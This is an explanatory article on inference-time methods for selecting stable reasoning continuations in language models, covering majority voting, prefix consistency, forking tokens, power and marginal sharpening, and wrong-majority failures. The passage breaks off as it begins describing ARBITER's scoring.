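# Selecting stable reasoning continuations in language models at inference time

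## How one problem yields many lines of reasoning

A large language model usually works on a hard question by writing out its reasoning before giving an answer. If a user sends the same question again, the model may write different reasoning and reach a different answer. One remedy is to retrain the model to give good answers more often. Another is inference-time selection, where "inference" means running a trained model. This method leaves the model unchanged and chooses among the texts it produces.

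Many selection methods look for stable answers, which stay the same when the model reasons further or when someone rewords the problem or questions the result. Researchers disagree about whether stability indicates that an answer is correct or only that the model has committed to it.

### Sampling

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a score $z_i$ to every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities:

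$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how widely the probabilities spread. If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The first token's probability rises to about 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 51% at 2. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. At a temperature of zero, it always takes the top-scoring token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

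A model's trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes before its answer. Each token in the trace becomes input for the tokens after it, so sampling one different token can change everything that follows. On a problem about discounts, one run might begin by setting up an equation and another by trying out prices, and the two traces would share little text from then on.

Setting the temperature to zero does not completely remove the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes what remains to batching. A provider's server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives slightly different scores, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The company's researchers sent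 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different texts, which matched for the first 102 tokens, according to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*. Some models no longer offer the temperature setting. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature that a user sends, according to the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models.

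### Counting answers

Pass@1, the basic measure of how well a model does on a problem, is the probability that a single sampled trace ends in the correct answer. If four of ten sampled traces are correct, the estimated Pass@1 is 40%.

Majority voting uses all ten traces. It samples $m$ traces independently, reads off their final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, and returns the most frequent one:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

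The indicator $\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 when trace $i$ ends in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is just a vote count. Suppose the ten traces end in 18 four times, in 26 three times, in 14 twice and in 9 once. The vote returns 18. If 18 is right, voting has produced a correct result from a model that is wrong more often than not, because its errors did not agree with one another. Had 26 come up five times, the vote would have returned 26, and more sampling would probably have made that mistake more secure. (Later papers call all the sampled solutions that reach one answer an answer basin.)

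Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method, which they called self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They argued that a problem with one right answer can usually be solved in more than one valid way, whereas faulty lines of reasoning are less likely to reach the same answer. With 40 traces per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school arithmetic problems rose from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. The accuracy of UL2, a much weaker model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

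They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave the trace, corrected for length. That scored 74.1%, no better than plain counting. The model gave right and wrong traces about the same probability, so nearly all the useful information came from how often an answer appeared. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) build on this in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* by sampling to favour answers that many plausible traces support, rather than individual texts with high probability under the model.

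### The answer distribution given a prefix

Voting looks only at where traces end. To see how they come to differ, one has to cut them open. The first part of a trace, up to some cut-off point, is a prefix. The model can finish it in many ways, and each continuation leads to some final answer. The answer distribution given a prefix is the probability of each final answer, averaged over all ways of finishing:

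$$P(a \mid x, c) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x, c)\,\mathbf{1}[r \text{ ends in } a]$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $c$ the prefix and $r$ a continuation. There are too many possible continuations to add up, so researchers regenerate the rest of the trace, say 100 times, and count how often each answer appears. The count is noisy, so an answer with a true share of 50% will usually appear between 40 and 60 times. With only 30 continuations, the typical error in the estimated share is almost twice as large.

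With an empty prefix, the distribution over final answers is the one that majority voting samples from, and the probability it gives to the correct answer is Pass@1. At the end of a finished trace, all the probability is on one answer. In between, the distribution at any point equals the average of the distributions after each possible next token, weighted by how likely that token is. This average doesn't show how much the next token could change the distribution. For example, a correct ending may have a probability of 50% when the next token is equally likely to raise it to 90% or lower it to 10%. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) states the general result that an exact forecast of whether a trace will end correctly is a martingale, meaning that its expected change at the next step is always zero.

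The probability that a model answers correctly when stopped partway through its reasoning can differ from the probability that it ends correctly if left to continue, and papers do not always distinguish the two. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the gap with two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending correctly. If stopped at once, the model would have a 75% chance of answering correctly from the first trace and only a 25% chance from the second. In an experiment, they took 90 points where a small reasoning model had a correct answer and inserted a sentence that announced an error and supplied a wrong answer. The model was right in 32% of cases when forced to answer at once and in 94% when left to continue, which is almost exactly its rate without the false correction.

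Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*, measured how the success rate changes along whole traces. For each of 500 mathematics questions, they took one trace that ended correctly and one that did not, and regenerated the remainder 32 times from each token. With a Llama model, the success rate along the correct traces rose from 54.2% at the start to 96.2% at token 512, while along the incorrect traces it fell. Part of this pattern results from the selection, since traces chosen for ending correctly must approach 100%. The point at which the two groups separate is more informative. After four tokens, continuations from a mathematics-tuned Qwen model succeeded 85.7% of the time on traces that ended correctly and 86.1% on traces that ended incorrectly. These openings were mostly restatements of the problem and shared setup, and did not predict the outcome.

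### Where continuations split

Reasoning traces that begin alike but end differently must diverge somewhere. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for these points of divergence in text generated by GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. They used seven tasks, ranging from coin-flip puzzles to story writing.

They first had the model write one response greedily, which they called the base path. At every token of that path they listed the alternatives to which the model had given a probability of at least 5%. They substituted each one in turn and let the model finish the text 30 times, and a second model read off the final answers. This gave an outcome distribution $o_{t,w}$ for each token $w$ at each position $t$, and a combined one for the position:

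$$o_t = \sum_w p(x_t = w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

This is the answer distribution given a prefix, excluding the rare tokens left out. Bigelow and colleagues still had to distinguish real breaks from small fluctuations. They reduced the series to one number per position, the distance between $o_t$ and the distribution at the start, and fitted a change-point model, which divides a series into straight segments and estimates where each one ends. They counted a response as containing a break only when the data favoured at least one change over none by more than nine to one.

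The clearest example is a question that required identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Until token 34, the leading answer among the sampled endings was Robin Tunney, which is correct. At token 34, the greedy base path instead names Mia Sara, who was born in 1967, and the distribution of answers collapses onto her. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" at that position leads to a very different set of answers.

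A forking token is one where a probable alternative would lead to a very different outcome. Not all forking tokens carry obvious meaning. In one arithmetic problem, the leading answer switched between $3,528 and $504, both wrong, depending on whether the next token was an opening parenthesis or the word "by". Breaks appeared in none of the coin-flip responses, 27% of responses to school arithmetic problems, 43% of those on a broad multiple-choice exam, and 63% of those on a task of joining the last letters of names. The analysis used about a million tokens per response, which limited the study to roughly 30 questions per task.

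Newer work has mostly confirmed that forks exist, but it has changed the picture of how many there are and what they look like. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested two models with 8 billion parameters, one of them a reasoning model trained to write long traces. With 200 or more continuations per position, the curves were smooth almost everywhere except at a few sharp forks. As the number of continuations grew, the disagreement between repeated estimates shrank at very nearly the rate that sampling error alone predicts. Many of the small jumps in plots based on few samples are therefore probably noise, and the 2024 study, also led by Bigelow, used 30 continuations per alternative. The new tests covered only multiple-choice questions and fairly short texts.

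Long traces can also be analyzed sentence by sentence. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) compared the final answers a model reached after a given sentence with those it reached after a sentence of different meaning in the same place, using 100 continuations for each condition. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, sentences that set out a plan or backtracked affected the final answer most. When the researchers instead forced the model to answer immediately, calculations seemed to matter most. These results can both hold, because a plan may determine which calculation the model will carry out, and therefore its answer, well before the model has done the calculation and can state the result. The study used only 20 traces, on ten problems of medium difficulty.

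How abruptly a trace settles on its answer is less clear. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, truncated traces after each sentence and forced an answer. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest single rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which suggests that one sentence largely settles the answer. This rise often came mid-trace, and in a Gemma model within the first quarter. However, they had discarded traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence only modestly, which favours large jumps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) places lasting commitment near the end of arithmetic traces, under a stricter definition in which any later wrong answer cancels an earlier right one. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found no single turning point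 in traces that a misleading hint had biased. When they copied progressively longer prefixes of those traces into a prompt without the hint, the share of continuations ending in the hinted answer usually rose gradually. Traces therefore often settle on an answer abruptly, but some do so gradually.

Scalena and colleagues also compared different traces of the same problem. On competition mathematics, the median overlap between the sets of provisional answers in two gpt-oss-20b traces was 0.71, where 1 means the sets are identical. Sampling again often produces the same few candidate answers in different words.

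High entropy, which means the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, has turned out to be an unreliable sign of a fork. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy across more than a million tokens from Qwen3-8B. The model was nearly certain of about half of them. The paper also uses the term "forking tokens" for the 20% with the highest entropy, which include many connecting words such as "however", "wait" and "suppose". But a model can be unsure which word to use when the answer is no longer in doubt. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), by researchers at Salesforce and the University of Minnesota, checked this on a trace from a 32-billion-parameter model by estimating the chance of success at 128 line breaks. Of ten forks chosen by entropy, six fell where every sampled continuation was already correct. Ten forks chosen by shifts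 in the model's forced answer captured 3.6 times as much of the change in the success rate. This was a single trace, but shifts in the forced answer also outperformed entropy in all eight of the paper's comparisons across models and benchmarks.

Deliberately branching a line of reasoning very early often lowered accuracy in *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026). On one set of competition problems, 83% of the branching points the method picked were inside or directly after a key reasoning step, often in the middle of an equation.

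### Three tests of stability

An answer is stable if it stays the same under a stated test. In the first test, extension, the model either reasons further or regenerates the rest of its trace from a prefix. For example, suppose a model splits a restaurant bill and concludes that each person owes 23 dollars. To test the answer by regeneration, someone deletes everything after the subtotal, lets the model finish again, and checks whether each person still owes 23 dollars.

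Reframing restates the problem in different words or a different form without changing its meaning. For example, "A shirt costs 40 dollars after a 20% discount; what did it cost before?" becomes "Eighty percent of what price is 40 dollars?", and the answer should still be 50 dollars.

Pressure is a challenge that brings no new evidence. For example, a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia, the user asks "Are you sure?", and the model either repeats Canberra or switches to Sydney. A model that said Sydney from the start could pass all three tests, so "stable" does not mean "correct".

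Researchers take four approaches to choosing among continuations. Some favor answers that recur across traces or regenerated endings, because they consider these more likely to be right. Others distrust the dominant answer, since a model can repeat the same mistake many times. A third group restates the problem when answers are unstable, because the instability may come from the wording rather than the reasoning. A fourth group scores the trace as it is written and drops or redirects weak continuations before they reach an answer.

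## The view that an answer which recurs is more likely to be right

The argument for trusting recurrent answers starts from Wang and colleagues' point that wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Voting measures recurrence across separate traces, but one can also test for it within a single trace by deleting the ending and checking whether the model reaches the same answer again. If right answers recur more often in this test than wrong ones, each trace contains evidence that a simple count of final answers leaves out.

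*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara et al., 2026) turned this idea into a selection method, and its results are the best evidence so far that reproducible answers are more likely to be correct.

### Cutting a trace and regenerating its ending

Prefix consistency starts from the same independent traces as majority voting. The software cuts each trace after the first 75% of its tokens, and the model writes a new ending from that point. Trace $i$ now supplies a pair of answers, the original $a_i$ and the regenerated $\tilde a_i$. Each answer $a$ receives a score equal to its share of the pair:

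$$c_i(a) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[a_i = a] + \mathbf{1}[\tilde a_i = a]}{2}$$

The score is 1 if both endings reach $a$, one half if only one does, and 0 if neither does. A weighting function $w$ converts scores into votes, and the answer with the most votes across all traces wins. The version that did best on hard problems cubes the score, so an answer gets a full vote when both endings reach it and an eighth of a vote when only one does.

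Suppose the right answer to a problem is 18, and five of ten traces end in 26, four in 18 and one in 14. Majority voting returns 26. After the cut, three of the four traces that had reached 18 reach it again, and the fourth moves to 14. Of the five that had reached 26, one reaches it again and the others move to 18, 14, 9 and 9. The trace that had reached 14 moves to 9. The answer 18 now has three full votes and two eighths of a vote, or 3.25, while 26 has one full vote and four eighths, or 1.5.

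If the scores are not cubed, the method reduces to an ordinary majority vote over all 20 answers, old and new. In this example 18 would still win, by eight to six.

Prefix consistency requires the text of the model's reasoning and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it, but not the model's token probabilities or its rating of itself. Many commercial providers hide or summarize their models' reasoning, so outsiders cannot apply the method to those models directly.

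### When reproducibility can overturn a majority

Two reproduction rates determine whether the method helps. The first, $r_C$, is the probability that a regenerated ending returns to the original answer when that answer is correct. The second, $r_W$, is the same probability when the original answer is wrong:

$$r_C = P(\tilde a_i = a_i \mid a_i \text{ correct}), \qquad r_W = P(\tilde a_i = a_i \mid a_i \text{ wrong})$$

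The simplest case is a problem with only two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Let $\pi$ be Pass@1, the probability that a single trace is correct. Each trace then produces one of four pairs:

| Original answer | Regenerated answer | Probability | Change in the right answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | $\pi\, r_C$ | $+w(1)$ |
| right | wrong | $\pi\,(1-r_C)$ | 0 |
| wrong | right | $(1-\pi)(1-r_W)$ | 0 |
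| wrong | wrong | $(1-\pi)\, r_W$ | $-w(1)$ |

A split pair gives the same fraction of a vote to each side, so it cancels out. Only the matching pairs affect the result, and the right answer's expected lead per trace is

$$w(1)\,\big[\pi\, r_C - (1-\pi)\, r_W\big]$$

With enough traces, the right answer wins if this quantity is positive, which means

$$\pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

If right and wrong answers are equally reproducible, the threshold is 50%, the same as for majority voting. If right answers reappear more often, the threshold falls below 50%, and the method can find a right answer that most traces miss. The weighting function makes no difference in this case, because $w(1)$ multiplies the whole expression.

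On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of 100 difficult science problems, gpt-oss-120b returned to its right answers 66.0% of the time and to its wrong ones 22.3% of the time, which puts the threshold at about 25%. For Nemotron2-9B, a smaller model from NVIDIA, the rates were 45.0% and 37.5%. Its threshold was therefore about 45%, which leaves little room for improvement over plain voting.

These thresholds are illustrative because Iwase and colleagues averaged the rates over many problems. They also found that $r_C$ falls as problems get harder for a model, while $r_W$ changes much less. On a problem that gpt-oss-120b gets right only a quarter of the time, $r_C$ is therefore probably below the 66% average, which would put the true threshold above 25%.

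The two-answer case is also unrealistic because a wrong trace that changes its answer must move to the right one. At the rates for gpt-oss-120b, a model with a Pass@1 of 30% would then give correct regenerated answers 74% of the time. In the experiments, regenerated answers were only about as accurate as the originals, so most wrong traces that changed their answer must have moved to another wrong one.

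With many possible answers, the main condition for recovering the right one is that more pairs repeat it than repeat any particular wrong answer. Suppose 30% of traces reach the right answer and 40% reach the most common wrong one. If those answers reappear at rates of 66% and 22.3%, then 19.8% of all pairs repeat the right answer and 8.9% repeat the wrong one, so the method would probably recover the right answer. But $r_W$ is an average over wrong answers, and the most common one may be unusually easy to reproduce. If it reappeared at a rate of 60%, 24% of all pairs would repeat it, and the method would select it instead.

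Iwase and colleagues checked how often this condition held on problems where a model had produced both right and wrong traces. It held for 64% of the science problems with gpt-oss-120b and about 36% with the two weakest models. On one set of mathematics problems, it held every time for two of the five models. These figures include problems that majority voting already gets right, so they measure how often the method should succeed, not how often it improves on voting.

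The position of the cut matters because a cut at the start only adds a fresh trace, and one at the end leaves nothing to regenerate. With gpt-oss-20b, Iwase and colleagues tried keeping 25%, 50% and 75% of each trace. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, moving the cut from 75% to 25% lowered $r_C$ from 87.8% to 73.0% and $r_W$ from 42.6% to 17.1%. The gap between them therefore grew on the AIME, but it shrank slightly on the science problems. Earlier cuts also take more computation, since the model has to rewrite more of each trace. They did not run this comparison for the other four models.

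### How well reproduction predicts correctness

The main experiment used two models from OpenAI, two from NVIDIA and one from Mistral, ranging from 9 to 120 billion parameters. Besides the science problems, it covered three mathematics competitions with 30 to 33 problems each. Each model wrote 128 traces per problem (64 for Mistral's Ministral) and one new ending for each trace. Right answers were more reproducible than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

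Iwase and colleagues then compared prefix consistency with several measures of a model's confidence. Self-certainty and DeepConf use the probabilities the model gave to tokens as it wrote. For the other measures, the model rates its finished answer, either as a percentage or through P(True), the probability it gives to the answer being "correct". They compared the measures by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct trace above a random wrong one. They calculated AUROC within each problem and then averaged the results. Pooling the problems would reward a score for recognizing easy problems, which does not help in choosing among answers to the same problem.

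Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 settings, usually around 0.7. The differences between models were large on the science problems:

| Model | $r_C$ | $r_W$ | Two-answer threshold | AUROC of prefix consistency | AUROC of best confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.0% | 22.3% | 25% | 0.719 | 0.570 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 55.4% | 14.0% | 20% | 0.707 | 0.587 |
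| Ministral3-14B | 56.4% | 26.0% | 32% | 0.652 | 0.505 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 50.9% | 24.7% | 33% | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45.0% | 37.5% | 45% | 0.537 | 0.620 |

For four of the five models, even the best confidence score was not far above 0.5, the value for guessing. With Ministral, self-certainty, DeepConf and P(True) were below 0.5 on all four benchmarks, so they tended to rank wrong traces above right ones. The results for stated percentages are less reliable because the software failed to extract a rating in 27% of cases.

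Prefix consistency did worse than another method in five settings. Three of these used Nemotron2-9B, where P(True) did better on the science problems and on two of the mathematics competitions. The other two used gpt-oss-120b, where a version of DeepConf based on the end of the trace did slightly better.

A high AUROC does not by itself show that the shared prefix adds information. When the right answer is the most common one, even a trace started from scratch will match right answers more often than wrong ones. The share of traces that reach the same answer would therefore also be a good predictor on easier problems, but it was not among the scores compared. The more persuasive evidence is that right answers remained more reproducible than wrong ones on problems with a Pass@1 below 50%, and that the method did better than majority voting in most settings.

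Nobody has yet explained why right answers are more reproducible. Wrong answers reappeared more often in mathematics than in science. Iwase and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that mathematical errors may be internally consistent miscalculations, while scientific errors may reflect gaps in knowledge.

### Accuracy, cost and repair

Majority voting becomes more accurate as it uses more traces, then levels off. Iwase and colleagues measured how many tokens each method needed to close 99% of the gap between single-trace accuracy and this plateau. Prefix consistency needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than majority voting, and up to 21 times fewer, including the tokens in the regenerated endings.

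These savings depend heavily on the choice of 99% as the target. With gpt-oss-120b on the science problems, voting needed about 45,000 tokens per problem to cover 75% of the distance, 107,000 to cover 90% and 2.5 million to cover 99%. Prefix consistency saved roughly a third of the tokens at the 75% target, half at 90% and 95% at 99%. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding the last, very slow stretch of improvement, on which many users would not spend the tokens anyway.

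The gains in accuracy were smaller. At a million tokens per problem, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on the science problems rose from 49.5% with voting to 50.8% with prefix consistency. Ministral's accuracy on the AIME rose from 53.5% to 59.5% using squared instead of cubed scores, one of the larger gains but only about two problems out of 30. The published error bars cover only the randomness from repeatedly sampling a fixed pool of traces, so they do not show how much the results would change with different problems.

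Prefix consistency was of little use in two situations. Nemotron2-9B's right and wrong answers to the science problems were almost equally reproducible, and at a million tokens the method scored 19.9%, against 20.3% for voting. On the AIME, a single trace from Nemotron3-30B was already correct 90% of the time and voting leveled off at 97%, so there was little left to gain. Prefix consistency used more tokens than voting there, while a simpler method, which stops sampling once one answer has a clear lead, needed only about a fifth as many as voting.

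The models themselves judged whether two differently written answers were equivalent, which could have biased the comparison. Iwase and colleagues repeated 12 of the settings with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Prefix consistency led the best confidence score in the same nine settings and trailed it in the same three.

Regenerating the end of a trace seldom corrects it. In the examples that Iwase and colleagues examined, a trace with flawed reasoning usually continued along similar lines and reached either the same wrong answer or a new one. In most settings, original and regenerated answers had about the same average accuracy, and where the difference was statistically clear, the regenerated answers were usually worse. For Nemotron3-30B on the AIME, accuracy fell from 90% to 77%. Adding the regenerated answers also did little to increase the number of problems with at least one correct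 answer.

The benefit must therefore come mainly from how the method weights answers. For gpt-oss-120b on the science problems, counting each new ending as one more ordinary vote gave 49.6% accuracy, almost the same as voting without them. Squaring the scores raised accuracy to 50.4%, and cubing them raised it to 50.8%. Ministral's result on the AIME is an exception. Its regenerated answers were more accurate than its original ones, and the extra votes alone produced most of the improvement.

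Recurrence within a single trace may not be enough to identify the right answer. An earlier method, SubthoughtReasoner, regenerates endings from many points along one trace and returns the most common answer. When Iwase and colleagues tested it on gpt-oss-20b, it did no better overall than majority voting with the same number of tokens. All its endings come from one line of reasoning, so an early mistake can affect most of them.

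### Sharpening whole outputs

Voting and prefix consistency both require a way to tell whether two answers are the same. Whole numbers are easy to compare, but two correct programs almost never match word for word. Another group of methods avoids the comparison by changing how the model samples so that it favors well-supported outputs.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a method called power sampling. It raises the probability of each complete output $y$, meaning the trace together with its answer, to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

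$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}$$

Power sampling makes probable outputs more probable and improbable ones less so, which researchers call sharpening. It sharpens the distribution over whole outputs, while lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. At a low temperature, the model may pick a token because many continuations follow it, even if each is fairly improbable. Power sampling gives more weight to a token that leads to a few highly probable continuations.

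The sum in the formula covers too many possible outputs to compute. Karan and Du approximate the result with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard technique for sampling from such distributions. The algorithm picks a random position in the text written so far, has the model regenerate everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on the two versions' relative probabilities. It repeats this many times as the text grows. The procedure resembles prefix consistency, but it selects new endings by their probability, regardless of whether the answer has changed.

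Karan and Du tested power sampling, which involves no training, on three models of up to about 7 billion parameters. It nearly matched reinforcement learning on competition mathematics and did better on some other tasks, including programming. However, Wang and colleagues had found that a model assigns about the same probability to right and wrong traces, which is a reason to doubt that the most probable output is the best guide to the right answer.

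A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a model can reach the right answer, 18, through three traces with a probability of 13.3% each, and a wrong answer, 26, through a single trace with a probability of 30%. The remaining 30% is spread over 300 rare traces that all end in different answers. With an exponent of 1.5, the probabilities of the answers change as follows:

| Sampling method | 18 (right) | 26 (wrong) | All other answers |
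|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own distribution | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Sharpening whole outputs | 46% | 51% | 3% |
| Sharpening answers | 59% | 39% | 2% |

Sharpening whole outputs raises the probability that a single sample gives the right answer, 18, from 40% to 46%. But it also makes 26 the most common answer, so a majority vote that succeeded before sharpening now fails. The three traces that reach 18 give the same answer, but the formula treats them as competing outputs.

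Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found the same effect in practice. In seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, majority voting scored lower with power samples, using an exponent of 4, than with ordinary samples, by as much as 18.5 percentage points. They showed that a fixed exponent changes the distribution much more on some problems than on others. If a model's possible traces differ widely in probability, an exponent that has a mild effect elsewhere can put nearly all the probability on a few of them. Their own version ranks the traces for each problem and limits the extra weight that the highest-ranked can receive, which reversed the losses.

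### Sharpening the answer

Arzhantsev and colleagues make a different change, which they call marginal sharpening. They first add up the probabilities of all the traces $z$ that lead to an answer $a$, and apply the exponent only to the total:

$$m(a \mid x) = \sum_z p(z, a \mid x), \qquad p_K(a \mid x) \propto m(a \mid x)^K$$

In the example above, the three traces that reach 18 now count together, and the right answer's lead grows instead of disappearing (last row of the table). As the exponent $K$ increases, the method approaches a majority vote with unlimited samples.

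When $K$ is a whole number, $m(a \mid x)^K$ has a simple meaning: it is the probability that $K$ independent traces all lead to the answer $a$. This suggests a practical procedure. The model first writes $K$ separate traces and stops each one before the answer. The software then builds a single answer, token by token, while reading all the traces in parallel. For each candidate token, it multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to that token after each of the traces:

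$$q(v \mid c) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{K} p(v \mid x, z_i, c)$$

Here $v$ is the candidate token and $c$ is the part of the answer written so far. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 70% and token B 30% after one trace, but gives A 10% and B 60% after another. The products are 0.07 for A and 0.18 for B, so B is more likely to be chosen. A token has to be reasonably plausible after every trace to get a high product. The full method can also combine several groups of traces, giving more weight to the groups that fit the answer so far.

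This is useful for programming. A trace that would have led to a slightly different program can still assign a fairly high probability to the one being written, so the traces can support a common solution even if each would have produced a different program.

Multiplying token by token is an approximation, because it ignores which complete answers can follow each token. Arzhantsev and colleagues tested a more exact version, which needs more computation, on programming problems. Of 62 pairs of programs, 41 were identical, 15 differed only in details such as variable names, and the other six used the same logic. The approximation seems to lose little, at least in that test.

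The main experiments used three Qwen3 models and limited each output to 8,192 tokens. With 32 traces, the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, scored as follows:

| Method | MATH-500 (mathematics) | HumanEval+ (short programs) | LiveCodeBench (contest programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 84.5% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Majority voting | 93.2% | 85.4% | 30.9% |
| Marginal sharpening, $K = 32$ | 92.4% | 87.8% | 34.3% |

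Majority voting remained slightly better in mathematics, where software can easily check whether two answers are equal. Its advantage was larger with a lower token limit. At 2,048 tokens, it scored 60.2% on MATH-500, against about 53% for marginal sharpening. Marginal sharpening did better on both programming benchmarks. Some of these differences are small, and the one on HumanEval+ is four problems out of 164.

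Marginal sharpening is also much faster than power sampling, which has to rewrite the same text repeatedly. With the 4-billion-parameter model on HumanEval+, marginal sharpening was more accurate and took about three minutes per problem, compared with 115 for power sampling. On the largest model, power sampling took more than four hours per prompt, so Arzhantsev and colleagues have no results for it there.

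Marginal sharpening cannot correct a model that favors a wrong answer. If the model gives a wrong answer with 40% probability and the right one with 30%, an exponent of 4 raises the ratio between them from 4:3 to more than 3:1. Prefix consistency also accounts for how easily each answer reappears, so it can sometimes reverse such a lead, but only when the wrong answer is hard to reproduce.

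## The view that the most stable answer may only be the dominant mistake

If a wrong answer is common and easy to reproduce, every method described so far will probably select it. More samples make this worse. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that when a model is more likely to reach one particular wrong answer than the right one, the chance that the right answer gets more votes falls to zero as the number of samples grows. Suppose a model reaches a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. The right answer would still get more votes in about a quarter of trials with 24 samples, but in only a tenth with 100 and fewer than one in a hundred with 400. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a similar result for sets of questions with two possible answers. As samples are added, the error rate of the vote cannot stay below the share of questions on which a single sample is more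 likely to be wrong than right.

On this view, stability measures how strongly a model favors an answer, and a model can favor an answer because it misreads the question the same way nearly every time. Suppose a shirt costs 40 dollars after a 20% discount, and the question asks for its original price. A model that usually adds 20% to 40 will answer 48 dollars instead of 50, and 48 will recur in both fresh traces and regenerated endings.

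### Answer basins and wrong majorities

The clearest account of this problem comes from the paper on ARBITER, a selection method from May 2026. The paper groups a model's sampled solutions into answer basins, one for each final answer. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school arithmetic problems, 24 solutions per question from the small model Qwen3-4B contained only 2.3 different answers on average. A wrong-majority failure occurs when the correct answer is among the samples but a wrong answer has a larger basin.

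ARBITER measures how much these failures lower accuracy by comparing majority voting with an "oracle", a hypothetical selector that picks the correct answer whenever it is among the candidates. Majority voting with Qwen3-4B scored 94.54% on GSM8K. An oracle choosing between the two most common answers would have scored 97.27%, or 36 more correct answers. (The abstract puts the oracle in the "mid-96% range", but the question counts in the body support 97.27%.) The gap was larger where voting scored lower. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.6% by voting, and an oracle would have reached 60.8% with the top two answers and 66.2% with the top five.

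ARBITER's developers explain basins by saying that traces are not independent. The software does sample them independently, but from the same answer distribution. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether this shared distribution is enough to explain agreement on wrong answers. They used some of a model's runs to estimate its preferences among the answers to each question, simulated independent votes with those preferences, and compared the result with the agreement in other runs. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement on wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on a multiple-choice science test and 59–78% on the AIME, though those runs came from a less controlled procedure. A model's preference for a particular wrong answer to a question therefore seems enough to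 explain most wrong majorities.

How often strong agreement between samples is misleading varies widely. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, but the model was slightly more accurate.

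These are older models, and the prompts in that comparison did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate among GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28% when the prompts did ask for it. Having only four options also makes agreement easier, and Ding found that some of the agreement came from a bias toward certain positions in the list.

Newer reasoning models look much better. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took majority votes over 16 responses from three open models on 150 competition mathematics questions, then sampled eight more responses. All eight agreed with the majority answer in 48% of cases, and the published figures imply that only about 4% of those answers were wrong. Unanimity was strong evidence of correctness in that setting, but all eight responses also agreed with the majority answer in 8% of the cases where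 it was wrong.

Researchers call such cases self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that larger models did not make these errors less often. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that consistency-based error detectors do worse than chance on them. That is nearly inevitable because these errors look consistent by definition, but it means no amount of resampling will expose them.

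### How ARBITER decides

ARBITER keeps the majority answer unless further evidence from the same model outweighs it. The model first writes 24 ordinary solutions, and the software groups them by final answer. The second-largest group becomes the challenger.

The model then writes 24 more solutions, called framed solutions. In each one, before calculating, it must state what quantity the question asks for, which people or things are involved, and which units and operations apply. Next, the model describes the reading of the problem behind each leading answer and writes about four guided solutions. Each guided solution starts with one of these readings as a hypothesis, which the model must confirm or reject by working through the problem.

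ARBITER combines the three sets of counts into one score:

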